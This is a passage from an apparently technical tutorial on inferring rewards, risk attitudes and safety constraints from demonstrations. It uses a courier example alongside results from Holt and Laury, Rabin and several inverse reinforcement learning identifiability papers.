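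The chance-constrained courier's answers so far also fit a penalty between 500 and 1,000, but another trip from the grid rules that out. The courier still refuses at g = 25 and p = 0.02, which would require a penalty of at least 1,250, but it accepted g = 5 at p = 0.005, which requires a penalty of at most 1,000. CVaR can't explain both answers either. When the risk quadruples, the gain a CVaR courier requires rises at most fourfold, so a CVaR courier that accepted 5 at a risk of 0.005 would accept 25 at 0.02.

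A penalty is harder to confirm because some risk-averse couriers behave as if they had one over a wider range of risks. A courier that looks at the worst 7.5% of outcomes and counts an entry as a loss of 30 behaves as if K were 400 up to a risk of 0.075. At higher risks, it needs a gain of 30. It gives the same answers as the penalized-reward courier on all the trips in the table, but only the risk-averse courier would accept a gain of 35 at p = 0.10. More generally, a courier that looks at the worst fraction β of outcomes and counts an entry as a loss of 400β matches the penalized-reward courier up to a risk of β. When β = 1, the courier averages over all outcomes with a loss of 400, so it is the penalized-reward courier. If the learner tests risks up to 0.3 and the required gain keeps rising, it can rule out couriers with β well below 0.3 but not those with β above 0.3.

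For a similar reason, the learner cannot establish that the courier follows a ban. If the strictly constrained courier refuses all nine trips in the grid, the smallest penalty consistent with those refusals is 25/0.005 = 5,000. If the learner can offer at most 100 and arrange a risk no smaller than 0.001, it can establish at most that the penalty is at least 100,000 or that the limit is below 0.001. Halving the smallest risk raises this minimum penalty as much as doubling the largest gain does, and may cost much less.

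To measure a limit on risk, the learner needs noise that makes some available moves riskier than the limit and others less risky. In the grid world of McPherson and colleagues, slips were too rare for this, and any limit from 0.014 up to 0.9 allowed the same moves. If moves went astray with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1, steering toward a forbidden cell would enter it with probability 0.3, and steering elsewhere would enter it with probability 0.1. A demonstrator that accepted the 0.1 risk but refused the 0.3 risk would have a limit between the two. The drawback is that the agent would go where it steers less than a third of the time.

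### Doubling all the stakes

So far only the gain has changed. If the learner can also change the loss, for example because the loss is a fine for entry, it can multiply all the stakes by the same number. The CVaR courier's choice stays the same, because CVaR is positively homogeneous and the risk of each route is multiplied by the same number. At p = 0.02 the courier accepts a gain of 10 with a loss of 20, and also a gain of 20 with a loss of 40.

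A courier with an exponential utility can reverse its choice. It takes the short route when

g > (1/θ) ln(1 − p + p · exp(θL))

where L is the loss and θ the risk coefficient. In the earlier example, with θ = 0.2 and p = 0.02, doubling the loss from 20 to 40 raised the threshold from 3.64 to 20.5, so the courier accepts a gain of 5 with a loss of 20 but refuses a gain of 10 with a loss of 40. In the formula θ and L appear only as a product inside the exponential, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling the courier's risk aversion.

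Shrinking the stakes also separates the two couriers. With a loss of 2, the exponential courier needs a gain of 0.049, not much above the average loss of 0.04, whereas the CVaR courier needs 0.8, still 20 times the average loss. Tiny stakes therefore make the exponential courier almost risk-neutral but leave the CVaR courier as cautious as before.

If the choice reverses when all the stakes are multiplied by the same positive factor, that rules out every coherent risk measure, since all of them are positively homogeneous. An unchanged choice is less informative. Couriers with a limit or a ban ignore the stakes, and a penalized-reward courier also makes the same choice if its penalty scales with them. Utilities of the form x^(1−r), for positive totals x, also give the same choices at every scale, because the multiplier factors out of every option's expected utility.

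### How people respond to larger stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people the scaling test with real money. Each participant chose ten times between a safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safe lottery four times and then switches, while a risk-averse person switches later. Holt and Laury then multiplied every amount by 20, 50 or 90. In some rounds the large amounts were hypothetical. In each real round, they paid out one randomly chosen decision.

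| Payments multiplied by | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With real money, people became more cautious as the stakes grew, which neither CVaR nor the utility x^(1−r) allows. Exponential utility fails in the other direction. The coefficient that predicts five safe choices at the original stakes predicts nine at 20 times those stakes, three more than people made on average. Holt and Laury got a much better fit from a formula that combines the two utilities:

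U(x) = (1 − exp(−a · x^(1−r))) / a

Holt and Laury (2002) estimated r at 0.269 and a at 0.029 in the utility function (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r)))/a. With these values, the coefficient of relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180, whereas it would be constant if utility were x^(1−r).

At 90 times the original stakes, 6 of 18 participants chose the safe lottery in every pair where the risky one could pay its low amount, which was $9 at those stakes. In the last of those pairs, they gave up about $136 in expected payoff to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9. A learner that saw only these choices might infer a ban on the $9 outcome. But at the original stakes, only about 1% of participants in the main sessions were that cautious, so a general refusal to risk the low payment is an unlikely explanation.

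Raising the hypothetical amounts hardly changed people's choices. Of 93 people who faced both versions at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. A learner that relies only on choices about imagined large stakes will therefore tend to underestimate people's caution. Real stakes are expensive, which is why Holt and Laury tested so few people at the highest level, where participants earned $226 on average.

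Everyone in these sessions faced the large real payments after practicing on smaller ones, so practice could explain part of the difference. Holt and Laury (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, removed this problem by giving each of 168 students only one set of ten choices. Multiplying real payments by 20 still raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying hypothetical payments by 20 raised it from 5.6 to 5.7.

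*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) found larger departures from expected utility at higher stakes in the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom.

### A small refusal that implies a huge one

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin proved what follows when a learner uses the same curved utility of wealth for large stakes as for small ones. If someone with a concave utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

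Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explains the idea with a smaller bet, an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Refusing it means that the next 11 dollars are worth no more to the person than the last 10. Since the utility is concave, a dollar must lose at least one eleventh of its value each time wealth rises by $21. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, these losses compound:

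value of all possible gains ≤ 21 · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231

If one unit of utility is the value of a dollar at present wealth, even an unlimited gain adds at most 231 units. Losing $231 subtracts at least 231 units, because each dollar is worth more to someone poorer. The person must therefore refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $231, however large the possible gain. Rabin's sharper calculation lowers this figure to $100.

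A learner would expect a ban to produce refusal however large the gain, but here an ordinary utility function and mild caution about $10 produce the same refusal. Rabin considers the small refusal realistic and the large one absurd, and concludes that something other than the curvature of utility over wealth makes people cautious about modest sums. Rabin favors loss aversion as the explanation, in which people judge changes from their present position and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

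Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) disagree in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*. They calculate the minimum risk aversion implied by refusing a gamble over a given range of wealth, compare it with measured coefficients, and conclude that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility. The minimum depends heavily on that range. Refusing the bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 at a wealth of $300,000 requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 270, but refusing it only when poor requires far less. Rabin replies that even refusals over a limited range have strange implications. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for $105 at even odds whenever their wealth is below $350,000 would, at $340,000, also refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670 at even odds.

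Singh and colleagues cite the theorem as a drawback of using exponential utilities in inverse reinforcement learning. They use coherent risk measures instead, which avoid this problem but predict that choices stay the same when all the stakes are scaled by the same factor, contrary to what Holt and Laury found. When the demonstrator is human, it is safer to fit the model to demonstrations at stakes close to those the learner will face, and to treat its predictions at larger stakes as untested.

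The courier keeps the gain even if it enters the zone, whereas someone who loses one of Rabin's bets wins nothing. A stakes test should let the courier keep the gain. If entry meant a loss of 20 and also forfeited the gain, the exponential courier with θ = 0.2 would refuse every risk above about 0.018, whatever the gain, because its utility for gains has a ceiling. The CVaR courier would refuse every risk of 0.05 or more, because its worst 5% of trips would all end in the zone with no gain to offset the loss. A learner that tested only large gains could then mistake both for couriers with a limit on the probability of entry. When they keep the gain, both couriers accept any risk once the gain exceeds 20.

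### Money earned and risk used up

The learner can also keep the trip the same and vary what happened before it. If the courier has a utility for the day's total earnings, its afternoon choice may depend on what it earned in the morning, whereas if it has a daily budget of violations, the choice will depend on how often it has already entered the zone. Earnings and entries tend to be correlated in ordinary data, because each entry lowers the day's earnings. The learner can separate them by paying the courier a bonus unrelated to the zone, or by refunding the loss after an entry.

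The table shows what two such couriers choose on the last trip of the day when g = 5, p = 0.10 and the loss is 20. One has logarithmic utility for the day's total. The other may enter the zone only once a day and has no other concern about it.

| Earned so far | Entries so far | Logarithmic utility | Budget of one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | long | short |
| 116 | 0 | short | short |
| 16 | 1 | long | long |
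| 116 | 1 | short | long |

With 16 units, the logarithmic courier could end the day with only 1, so it avoids the risk. With 116 units, the same loss matters much less. The budget courier refuses the short route once it has used its one entry, regardless of its earnings.

A courier whose choices don't depend on its past earnings may still have a curved utility. Under exponential utility, past earnings multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so they don't change the choice. They also don't affect a CVaR courier that evaluates each trip separately, because CVaR is translation invariant and past earnings shift every option's value by the same amount. If choices depend on past entries, the cause may be a budget or, as in the earlier two-trip example, a penalty that applies only from the second entry. Raising the afternoon's gain would distinguish them, since a large enough gain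 would outweigh the penalty but not a budget.

Lazzati and Metelli tested whether earnings so far affected the choices of 15 members of their lab. The participants considered a game with four levels and five moves, starting at the second level. Staying put at the second, third or top level paid 30, 100 or 500 euros respectively. A riskier move paid double but had a one in five chance of dropping the player a level, and a third move paid nothing but had a one in three chance of moving the player up a level. The participants knew all the probabilities and payments. They said what they would do in more than 30 combinations of level, move number and money already won.

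Ten of the 15 people gave at least some answers that depended on the money they had already won. A utility function over total winnings can explain this, but a constraint can't, because the game had no forbidden level and no budget. The evidence is limited because the group was small and technically trained, and the money was hypothetical. Each question also stated the past winnings, which may have prompted people to take them into account.

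Lazzati and Metelli also checked how well particular utilities fit. For each utility, they measured the share of the best achievable expected utility that each person's answers lost, which would be zero if the utility were exactly right. The average loss was 28% for a risk-neutral utility, 13% for a square-root utility, and 22% for a utility fitted to each person's answers about single gambles. Attitudes that people express about one gamble may therefore predict a sequence of choices poorly. For two participants, all four utilities tested fitted almost perfectly, so their answers were very weak evidence of their attitude to risk.

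Holt and Laury found no such dependence on past winnings. Their participants returned to the original small stakes at the end and made about as many safe choices as at the start. Twenty-one of those who had just won $77 didn't change, 11 became more cautious and 14 became less cautious. The two results are compatible if people add up their winnings within one game but treat a new task as a fresh start. If so, a learner can use the history test only when the demonstrator sees the earlier and later choices as part of the same task.

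### A ban when every route carries some risk

All the tests so far have assumed that the long route is perfectly safe. If it has even a small chance of ending in the zone, a literal ban forbids both routes and predicts nothing about which one the courier takes. In the grid world of McPherson and colleagues, every move from a cell next to a forbidden one has at least a 1.4% chance of entering it, so an agent that reached such a cell would have no allowed move. They avoid this by never letting the limit for a dangerous state x′ fall below

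Ψ(x′) = max over x of min over a of P(x′ | x, a)

where x ranges over the states from which x′ is reachable in one step. For each of those states, the formula finds the action least likely to lead to x′, and then takes the largest of these minimum risks. The strictest rule the method can infer is therefore a low limit on probability.

The ban can also be restated as a rule that the courier always takes the route with the least risk and considers the gain only to break ties. This rule can disagree with a single limit on risk. Suppose the safest route from the north depot has a risk of 0.003, while the south depot has one route with a risk of 0.001 and a more profitable one with a risk of 0.002. A single limit has to be at least 0.003 to allow any route from the north depot, so it also allows the more profitable route from the south depot, which the least-risk rule forbids.

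The least-risk rule also has an implausible consequence that a learner can test. A courier following it would give up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk, such as 1,000 units to lower the risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009. A penalized-reward courier with K = 400 would give up at most 0.04 units for the same reduction. Few people would always make the first trade, so a person who says they never take a risk may mean something narrower, such as a ban on driving into the zone on purpose.

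Unavoidable risk can also help the learner tell the couriers apart. Suppose a storm raises the risk from 0 to 0.01 on the long route and from 0.005 to 0.015 on the short one, and the gain is 5. The penalized-reward courier considers only the difference in risk, which is still 0.005, so it keeps taking the short route. The risk-averse courier does too, because both risks are below 0.05. The chance-constrained courier switches to the long route because the short one now exceeds its limit. In a worse storm, with risks of 0.012 and 0.017, neither route would meet that limit, and the learner would have to restate the limit as well.

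### Small risks as the courier sees them

These tests rely mostly on small probabilities, which are the ones a human demonstrator is most likely to misjudge. The learner sets p, but the courier acts on its own estimate of p. If a chance-constrained courier with a limit of 0.01 mistakes a risk of 0.005 for 0.015, it refuses the short route and looks strictly constrained. If a strictly constrained courier treats any risk below 0.001 as zero, it takes the short route at p = 0.0005 and appears to have a limit of about 0.001.

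Presenting many small risks together can show whether a strictly constrained courier is rounding small risks to zero. A thousand trips with a risk of 0.0005 each have a combined risk of 39%. A courier that rounds would take each trip on its own but refuse a contract for all thousand once it learned the total, while a courier with a real limit of 0.001 on each trip would accept the contract.

With people, such a difference can also come from how they group their choices. Rabin discusses a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who turned down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but would have accepted a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets together have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall, which Rabin considers negligible. He points to loss aversion, which can lead a person to turn down one such bet but accept a hundred together. He adds that people often judge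 risky choices one at a time and might refuse the bet on each of a hundred days. A learner that compares single trips with a contract should therefore also vary how it presents the same total risk before treating a changed answer as evidence of a ban.

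## Comparing the demonstrator across several environments

In the previous section, the learner chose the gain and risk of each trip. Most learners have to work with records that nobody designed as tests, such as a courier's log from several districts of a city. Such a log can still separate the explanations, because one fixed rule has to fit every district.

### Intersecting the feasible sets

Each district has its own feasible set, and the feasible set for the whole log is the intersection of these sets. Suppose the short route gains 2 at a risk of 0.008 in the harbor district, 6 at a risk of 0.012 in the market district, and 12 at a risk of 0.04 in the hill district. The table shows what each of the four couriers chooses in each district, and which fixed penalties and limits per trip fit all three of that courier's choices.

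| Courier | Harbor | Market | Hill | Penalties that fit | Limits that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized-reward, K = 400 | long | short | long | 300 to 500 | none |
| Risk-averse, worst 5%, loss 20 | long | short | long | 300 to 500 | none |
| Chance-constrained, limit 0.01 | short | long | long | none | 0.008 up to 0.012 |
| Strictly constrained | long | long | long | 500 or more | below 0.008 |

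In any single district, some penalty explains the chance-constrained courier's behavior. But no single penalty explains both its short trip in the harbor, which requires a penalty of at most 250, and its refusal in the market, which requires at least 500. A penalty that has to change from task to task indicates a fixed limit. For the penalized-reward courier, one penalty fits every district, but the apparent limit changes from below 0.008 in the harbor to at least 0.012 in the market.

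An empty intersection rules out only the family of explanations that the learner intersected. CVaR can't explain the chance-constrained courier's log either, because the courier took the short route in the harbor but refused it in the market, where the gain was three times as large and the risk only one and a half times as large. A curved utility can explain the log. Suppose an entry subtracts 20 units of reward, each unit of reward below zero lowers the courier's utility by 1, the first 2 units above zero raise it by 0.15 in total, and the next 4 raise it by another 0.015. This courier takes the short route in the harbor and refuses it in the market and on the hill.

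### A utility from one environment, or from all of them

Lazzati and Metelli ask how much it matters that many utilities fit the same demonstrations. Their learner is given the reward and infers the utility in order to predict the demonstrator's behavior in a new environment, imitate the demonstrator, or assess other policies as the demonstrator would. They prove that demonstrations from a single environment can be insufficient for each of these purposes.

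For prediction, as the previous section explained, rival utilities can disagree completely after a change in the transition probabilities (Proposition 4.1) or the reward (Proposition 4.2). For imitation, a policy can be as close to optimal as we like under one utility and still fall short by at least 1 under the other, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps H (Proposition 4.3). For assessment, two such utilities can differ by 1 in the value they assign to the same policy (Proposition 4.4). These four results show that such failures can occur, but not that they occur in every environment.

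Proposition 4.5 covers the opposite extreme, where the learner sees all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible transition law, starting state and reward. Only one utility then fits, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

The standard way to measure a utility shows why this is enough. Offer the demonstrator a sure total x or a gamble that pays a high total with probability q and a low total otherwise. As q rises, the demonstrator switches to the gamble at exactly the point where

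U(x) = q · U(high) + (1 − q) · U(low)

The learner can identify this point because both options are optimal there. Each step gives a reward of at most 1, so a single gamble may not span the whole range from 0 to H, but gambles over overlapping ranges can be linked to cover it.

No real log comes close to these conditions, and the proposition doesn't specify how many environments would give a useful approximation. It also assumes that the demonstrator has a utility. If the courier obeys a limit instead, no utility fits a rich enough log, just as none fit the earlier refusal at a gain of 21.

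### Two levels of noise and one reward

When the reward itself is unknown, two environments can be enough. Suppose the learner knows neither what the short route is worth to a penalized-reward courier, g, nor its penalty K, and the courier chooses somewhat randomly at a temperature of 1. The logarithm of the odds that it takes the short route is then g − pK. In a district with p = 0.02, the courier takes the short route on 4.7% of trips, so the log-odds are −3. That fits g = 5 with K = 400, but also g = 0 with K = 150 or g = 10 with K = 650. In a district with p = 0.01, it takes the short route on 73% of trips, so the log-odds are 1:

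g − 0.02K = −3

g − 0.01K = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives K = 400, and then g = 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for demonstrators of this kind. Watching one environment long enough reveals the policy π, but for any numbers v(s) that we assign to the states, the reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

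makes that policy optimal, with v(s) as the value of being in state s. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown entries and the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. This freedom is the potential shaping described earlier. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions.

A second environment with the same reward but a different transition law or discount factor gives a second formula for r(s, a). Setting the two formulas equal gives linear equations for the state values in both environments. If these equations determine the state values up to a constant, the learner knows the reward up to a constant.

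Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. They place the matrices I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a) side by side for each action a, then stack the results for all the actions. Here I is the identity matrix, and P₁(a) and P₂(a) hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

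In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. In a grid of 100 cells, it was enough for moves to go astray more often in one environment (noise setting 0.4) than in the other (0.2). Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator in an environment that changes over time would serve as well as two, so a courier's log from before and after roadworks could be enough.

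The two environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors grow when the equations are nearly redundant. In the courier example, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds changes the estimate of K by 10 when the risks are 0.01 and 0.02, but by 100 when they are 0.020 and 0.021.

Some rewards can't be identified, however many environments the demonstrator is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. A courier that enjoys sunny days makes the same choices as one that doesn't, because neither can affect the weather. This gap is harmless as long as no future environment gives the agent influence over the variable.

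Whether the learned reward transfers may therefore matter more than whether it is exact. Demonstrations in two environments are enough for the reward to transfer to a third if and only if demonstrations in the third would not narrow the possible rewards any further (Theorem 11). In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrators after the fourth added no information about the reward. More than one reward still fit the demonstrations, but the one the learner had found led to the optimal policy under a new distribution of winds.

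All of this assumes that the demonstrator has no limit on its risk. Suppose the courier values the short route at 5, has no penalty, and must keep its average risk at or below 0.01. At p = 0.02 it takes the short route on half its trips, and at p = 0.04 on a quarter. A learner that solves the two equations above finds a gain of 1.10 and a penalty of 55. It can't detect the mistake from these data, because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution. A third district with p = 0.01 would expose it. The fitted values predict that the courier takes the short route on 63% of trips there, but it does so on 99%, because its limit no longer binds. Two environments are enough to identify a penalized reward if the demonstrator has one, but checking whether it does takes at least a third.

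### Transferring a reward learned under limits

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies demonstrators who do have limits, and again assumes that the learner knows the costs and limits. In Theorem 4.12, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider when a learned reward transfers to all other limits, including none, and to all transition laws in some neighborhood of the original, however small. With entropy or similar regularization, every reward that fits the demonstrations gives the right behavior in all of these settings if and only if all such rewards differ from the true one only by a constant. If the learner allows every possible reward and there is more than one state, demonstrations from a single environment never meet this condition, because potential shaping always yields other rewards that fit and differ by more than a constant.

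Proposition 4.14 gets around the problem by restricting the rewards. Suppose every candidate reward is a weighted sum of known features, collected in a matrix Φ. Let Ξ collect all the directions in which shaping and the costs can change the reward. If

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

then no change in the feature weights can pass for shaping or for a cost, and one environment identifies the reward exactly.

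This condition rules out cases where a limit and a penalty are competing explanations of the same behavior. To represent a penalty on entering the zone, a learner needs the number of entries as a reward feature. If the limit applies to the same entries, that feature is also a column of Ξ, and the condition fails. The proposition therefore helps when the demonstrator is already known to have a limit, but not when the learner must infer whether there is one.

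The experiment in the 36-cell grid described earlier illustrates both results. The agent's moves succeed 90% of the time, two cells carry a reward of 0.5, and the learner sees the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure. The 20 reward features on the edge satisfy the rank condition, but the 36 features on all cells don't. After learning, the researchers removed the limits and compared each learner's behavior with what the demonstrator would do without them.

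| Learner | Reward features | Difference with limits | Difference without limits | Value lost without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the limits | edge | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Models the limits | all cells | almost 0 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | edge | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | all cells | 0.009 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Of the two learners that ignored the limits, the one that fitted the demonstrations better did worse after the change. It had modeled the limits as penalties, so it kept avoiding the two blocks of cells after they were no longer forbidden. The experiment changed only the limits, so it doesn't test transfer to new transition laws. The paper leaves to future work the problem of learning from several demonstrators whose transition laws and limits differ.

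### A constraint that many tasks share

When the rewards are known but the constraint isn't, more tasks can also correct false prohibitions. A learner that watches one task may infer that everything the demonstrator had no reason to do is forbidden. A second task can give the demonstrator a reason to do some of those things, and doing them shows the learner that they are allowed.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this idea. For example, a kitchen robot should break no plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The tasks share their transition law and constraint but have different, known rewards. For each task, the method first finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current candidate constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalize whatever these policies do more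 than the demonstrators did, summed over all tasks, and repeats both steps.

The method shares one cost function across the tasks but fits a separate multiplier for each. The separate multipliers matter because the penalty implied by a limit changes with the task. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues prove that when two demonstrators are under the same limit, there may be no single penalty that makes both policies optimal, even if the learner knows both rewards. The courier with an average limit of 0.01 is an example, because it splits its trips evenly whether the gain is 5 or 10.

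Kim and colleagues also prove how much variety it takes to identify the cost function up to its scale. The learner essentially needs as many different optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. The cost limit must keep each policy from earning a higher reward, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. A grid of 36 cells with four actions would require 144 such demonstrators. They consider this too demanding, so they prove a weaker but more useful result. If the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, then after enough of them the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators', on average over new tasks from that distribution. Because this guarantee is only an average, a policy could still be unsafe in a rare task.

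One test of learning constraints from demonstrations used a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. In each of ten tasks, it had to get from a starting point on the left to a cell in the rightmost column. A constraint learned from a single task included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them, by averaging or taking the maximum, also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks recovered the walls approximately, and after one round the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations.

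All the demonstrators in the maze had learned under the real constraint. The result is good evidence that varied tasks can show where a constraint lies. But a large enough penalty for each step through a wall would have led to much the same demonstrations, so the result is no evidence that varied tasks can show whether the demonstrator has a constraint.

Lindner and colleagues do not need to know the rewards or the transition law. They treat every mixture of the demonstrators' average behavior as safe and guarantee nothing outside these mixtures. This is correct if the constraint limits average cost, because mixing policies that meet such a limit gives a policy that also meets it. A penalized-reward courier, however, has no fixed safe set, because the risk it accepts depends on the gain. The courier with K = 400 accepts a risk of 0.02 for a gain of 10 but would refuse it for a gain of 1,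 while the method would treat the same average risk as acceptable in both cases.

Other work differs over whether a shared constraint carries over to new dynamics. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, combine safe demonstrations from several tasks with paths that the demonstrators passed up even though they scored better on the task objective. They report that their method generalizes across dynamics and recovers a region guaranteed to lie inside the forbidden one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that inverse constraint learning in general recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the set of failures themselves. If a one-way street leads into the forbidden zone, the learner will forbid the street as well, although a courier on foot could safely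 enter it and turn around. The states from which failure is inevitable depend on the vehicle, so pooling logs from vans and bicycles can produce a constraint that is right for neither.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task approach to train functions that help a controller keep a system inside a safe region. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* removes the requirement that the learner know which demonstrator produced each demonstration. It sorts the demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and forbids a state only if doing so makes every group's demonstrations more likely. This guards against mistaking one group's preference for a prohibition, but the method can still make this mistake with a penalty that all the groups share.

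None of these theorems covers all four explanations of the courier's caution. Those of Cao et al. and Rolland et al. cover rewards, and so penalties, for demonstrators without limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's cover rewards when the limits are known, and Lazzati and Metelli's cover utilities when the reward is known. Those of Kim et al. and Lindner et al. cover constraints on average cost. Under each guarantee, the learner can find the right member of one family if the demonstrator belongs to it. To compare the families, the learner has to fit each one to the same log and see which fail, as in the three districts above.

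### When the rule changes between tasks

Intersecting feasible sets makes sense only if the demonstrator follows the same rule in every task. Suppose a penalized-reward courier counts an entry as a loss of 200 when alone in the harbor, but 600 in the market and on the hill, where a supervisor rides along. The courier then takes the short route in the harbor and refuses it in the other two districts. The chance-constrained courier produces the same log, so a learner that assumes a shared rule will rule out every penalty and place the limit between 0.008 and 0.012. Two couriers with penalties of 200 and 600 would also produce this log if the learner treated their trips as one person's.

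An observer can also mistake a risk limit for a fixed penalty. Suppose a company lets its couriers take more risk for more valuable deliveries, with a limit of g/400 on each trip, where g is the gain from the delivery. The couriers then behave as if they had a fixed penalty of 400. The limit is 0.0125 at a gain of 5 and 0.025 at a gain of 10, which are the highest risks that a courier with that penalty would accept.

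Such changes are common in practice. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the distance a driver should keep from other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. If a learner records the distances but not the weather, the limit will seem to change for no reason. Adding the weather to the state may let a single rule fit again.

If the learner lets the rule change freely between districts, it can fit any log with either a different penalty or a different limit for each district, so comparing districts provides no evidence. It therefore has to assume that the rule stays the same, and it needs some way to check that assumption. One way is to compare repeated trips under the same conditions. If the courier's share of short trips at the same gain and risk changes between weeks by more than chance would explain, something other than the task has changed.

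Another check is whether the implied price changes across districts as it would under a limit. If the courier has a limit on average risk, the implied price must equal g/p wherever the limit binds and fall to zero where it doesn't, while the average risk stays at 0.01. A change of mood would be unlikely to produce that pattern over many districts. Supervision might produce something closer to it, because supervisors tend to go where the risks are, so it helps to look at the days when the supervisor was absent.

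### Many tasks at the same risk

How the tasks differ matters more than how many there are. Suppose the log covers a thousand districts with gains from 1 to 100, but the risk is 0.02 in all of them. As before, the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers switch to the short route at a gain of 8, and the other two never take it, so the log separates the first pair from the second. Adding a million more districts at the same risk would not separate the couriers any further.

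The risk-averse courier's settings also remain uncertain. A threshold of 8 is consistent with either a loss of 20 and attention to the worst 5% of outcomes, or a loss of 8 and attention to the worst 2%.

Varying only the reward has the same weakness in Rolland and colleagues' test. If both environments have the same transition law and discount factor, the two halves of the matrix are identical and its rank is n instead of 2n − 1, so the second environment adds nothing. The tasks in the maze experiment also shared a transition law. Changing the ant's destination helped to locate the walls but gave no information about how much risk of crossing one a demonstrator would accept.

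Ordinary data can also lack variety if the gain and the risk vary together. Short cuts that save more time may well be more dangerous. If the gain is always 300 times the risk, the courier with K = 400 refuses every short cut in the city, and the log is evidence only that its penalty is at least 300.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pools tasks, assuming that they combine a few shared components in different proportions. This lets a learner fill in states that some tasks never visit, but only if the tasks that do visit a state together vary in every component. In simulations, pooling recovered the direction in which the reward changed where single-task estimates had it backwards.

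The log from the courier's thousand districts can't separate all four couriers. Two more districts would be enough if they offered two of the trips from the previous section, a gain of 5 at a risk of 0.005 and a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.10.

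## Choosing the next question for the demonstrator

A learner that can arrange the courier's trips can test its explanations instead of waiting for the right trips to appear in a log. It lists the explanations it considers possible, looks for a trip on which they predict different choices, and offers the courier that trip. After the courier chooses, the learner lowers its confidence in the explanations that predicted the wrong route and looks for a trip that separates the rest. Because it uses earlier answers to choose each trip, it doesn't waste questions on explanations it has already ruled out.

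### Two questions in place of three

Expected information gain is a standard way to compare questions before asking them. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it as the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it:

EIG(question) = H(explanation) − E[H(explanation | answer)]

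H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 2 bits for four. Dubey and colleagues use the formula to choose planning games that reveal how far ahead a player thinks and how much it remembers. With simulated players, no single game was best for every purpose.

Suppose the learner knows the four couriers' settings and considers all four equally likely, and each courier always follows its rule. A gain of 10 at a risk of 0.02 divides them two and two, because the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers take the short route and the other two refuse. The answer is worth 1 bit. A gain of 5 at a risk of 0.005 separates only the strictly constrained courier from the rest, and a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.10 separates only the risk-averse one. Either of these trips is worth

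¼ · log₂ 4 + ¾ · log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits

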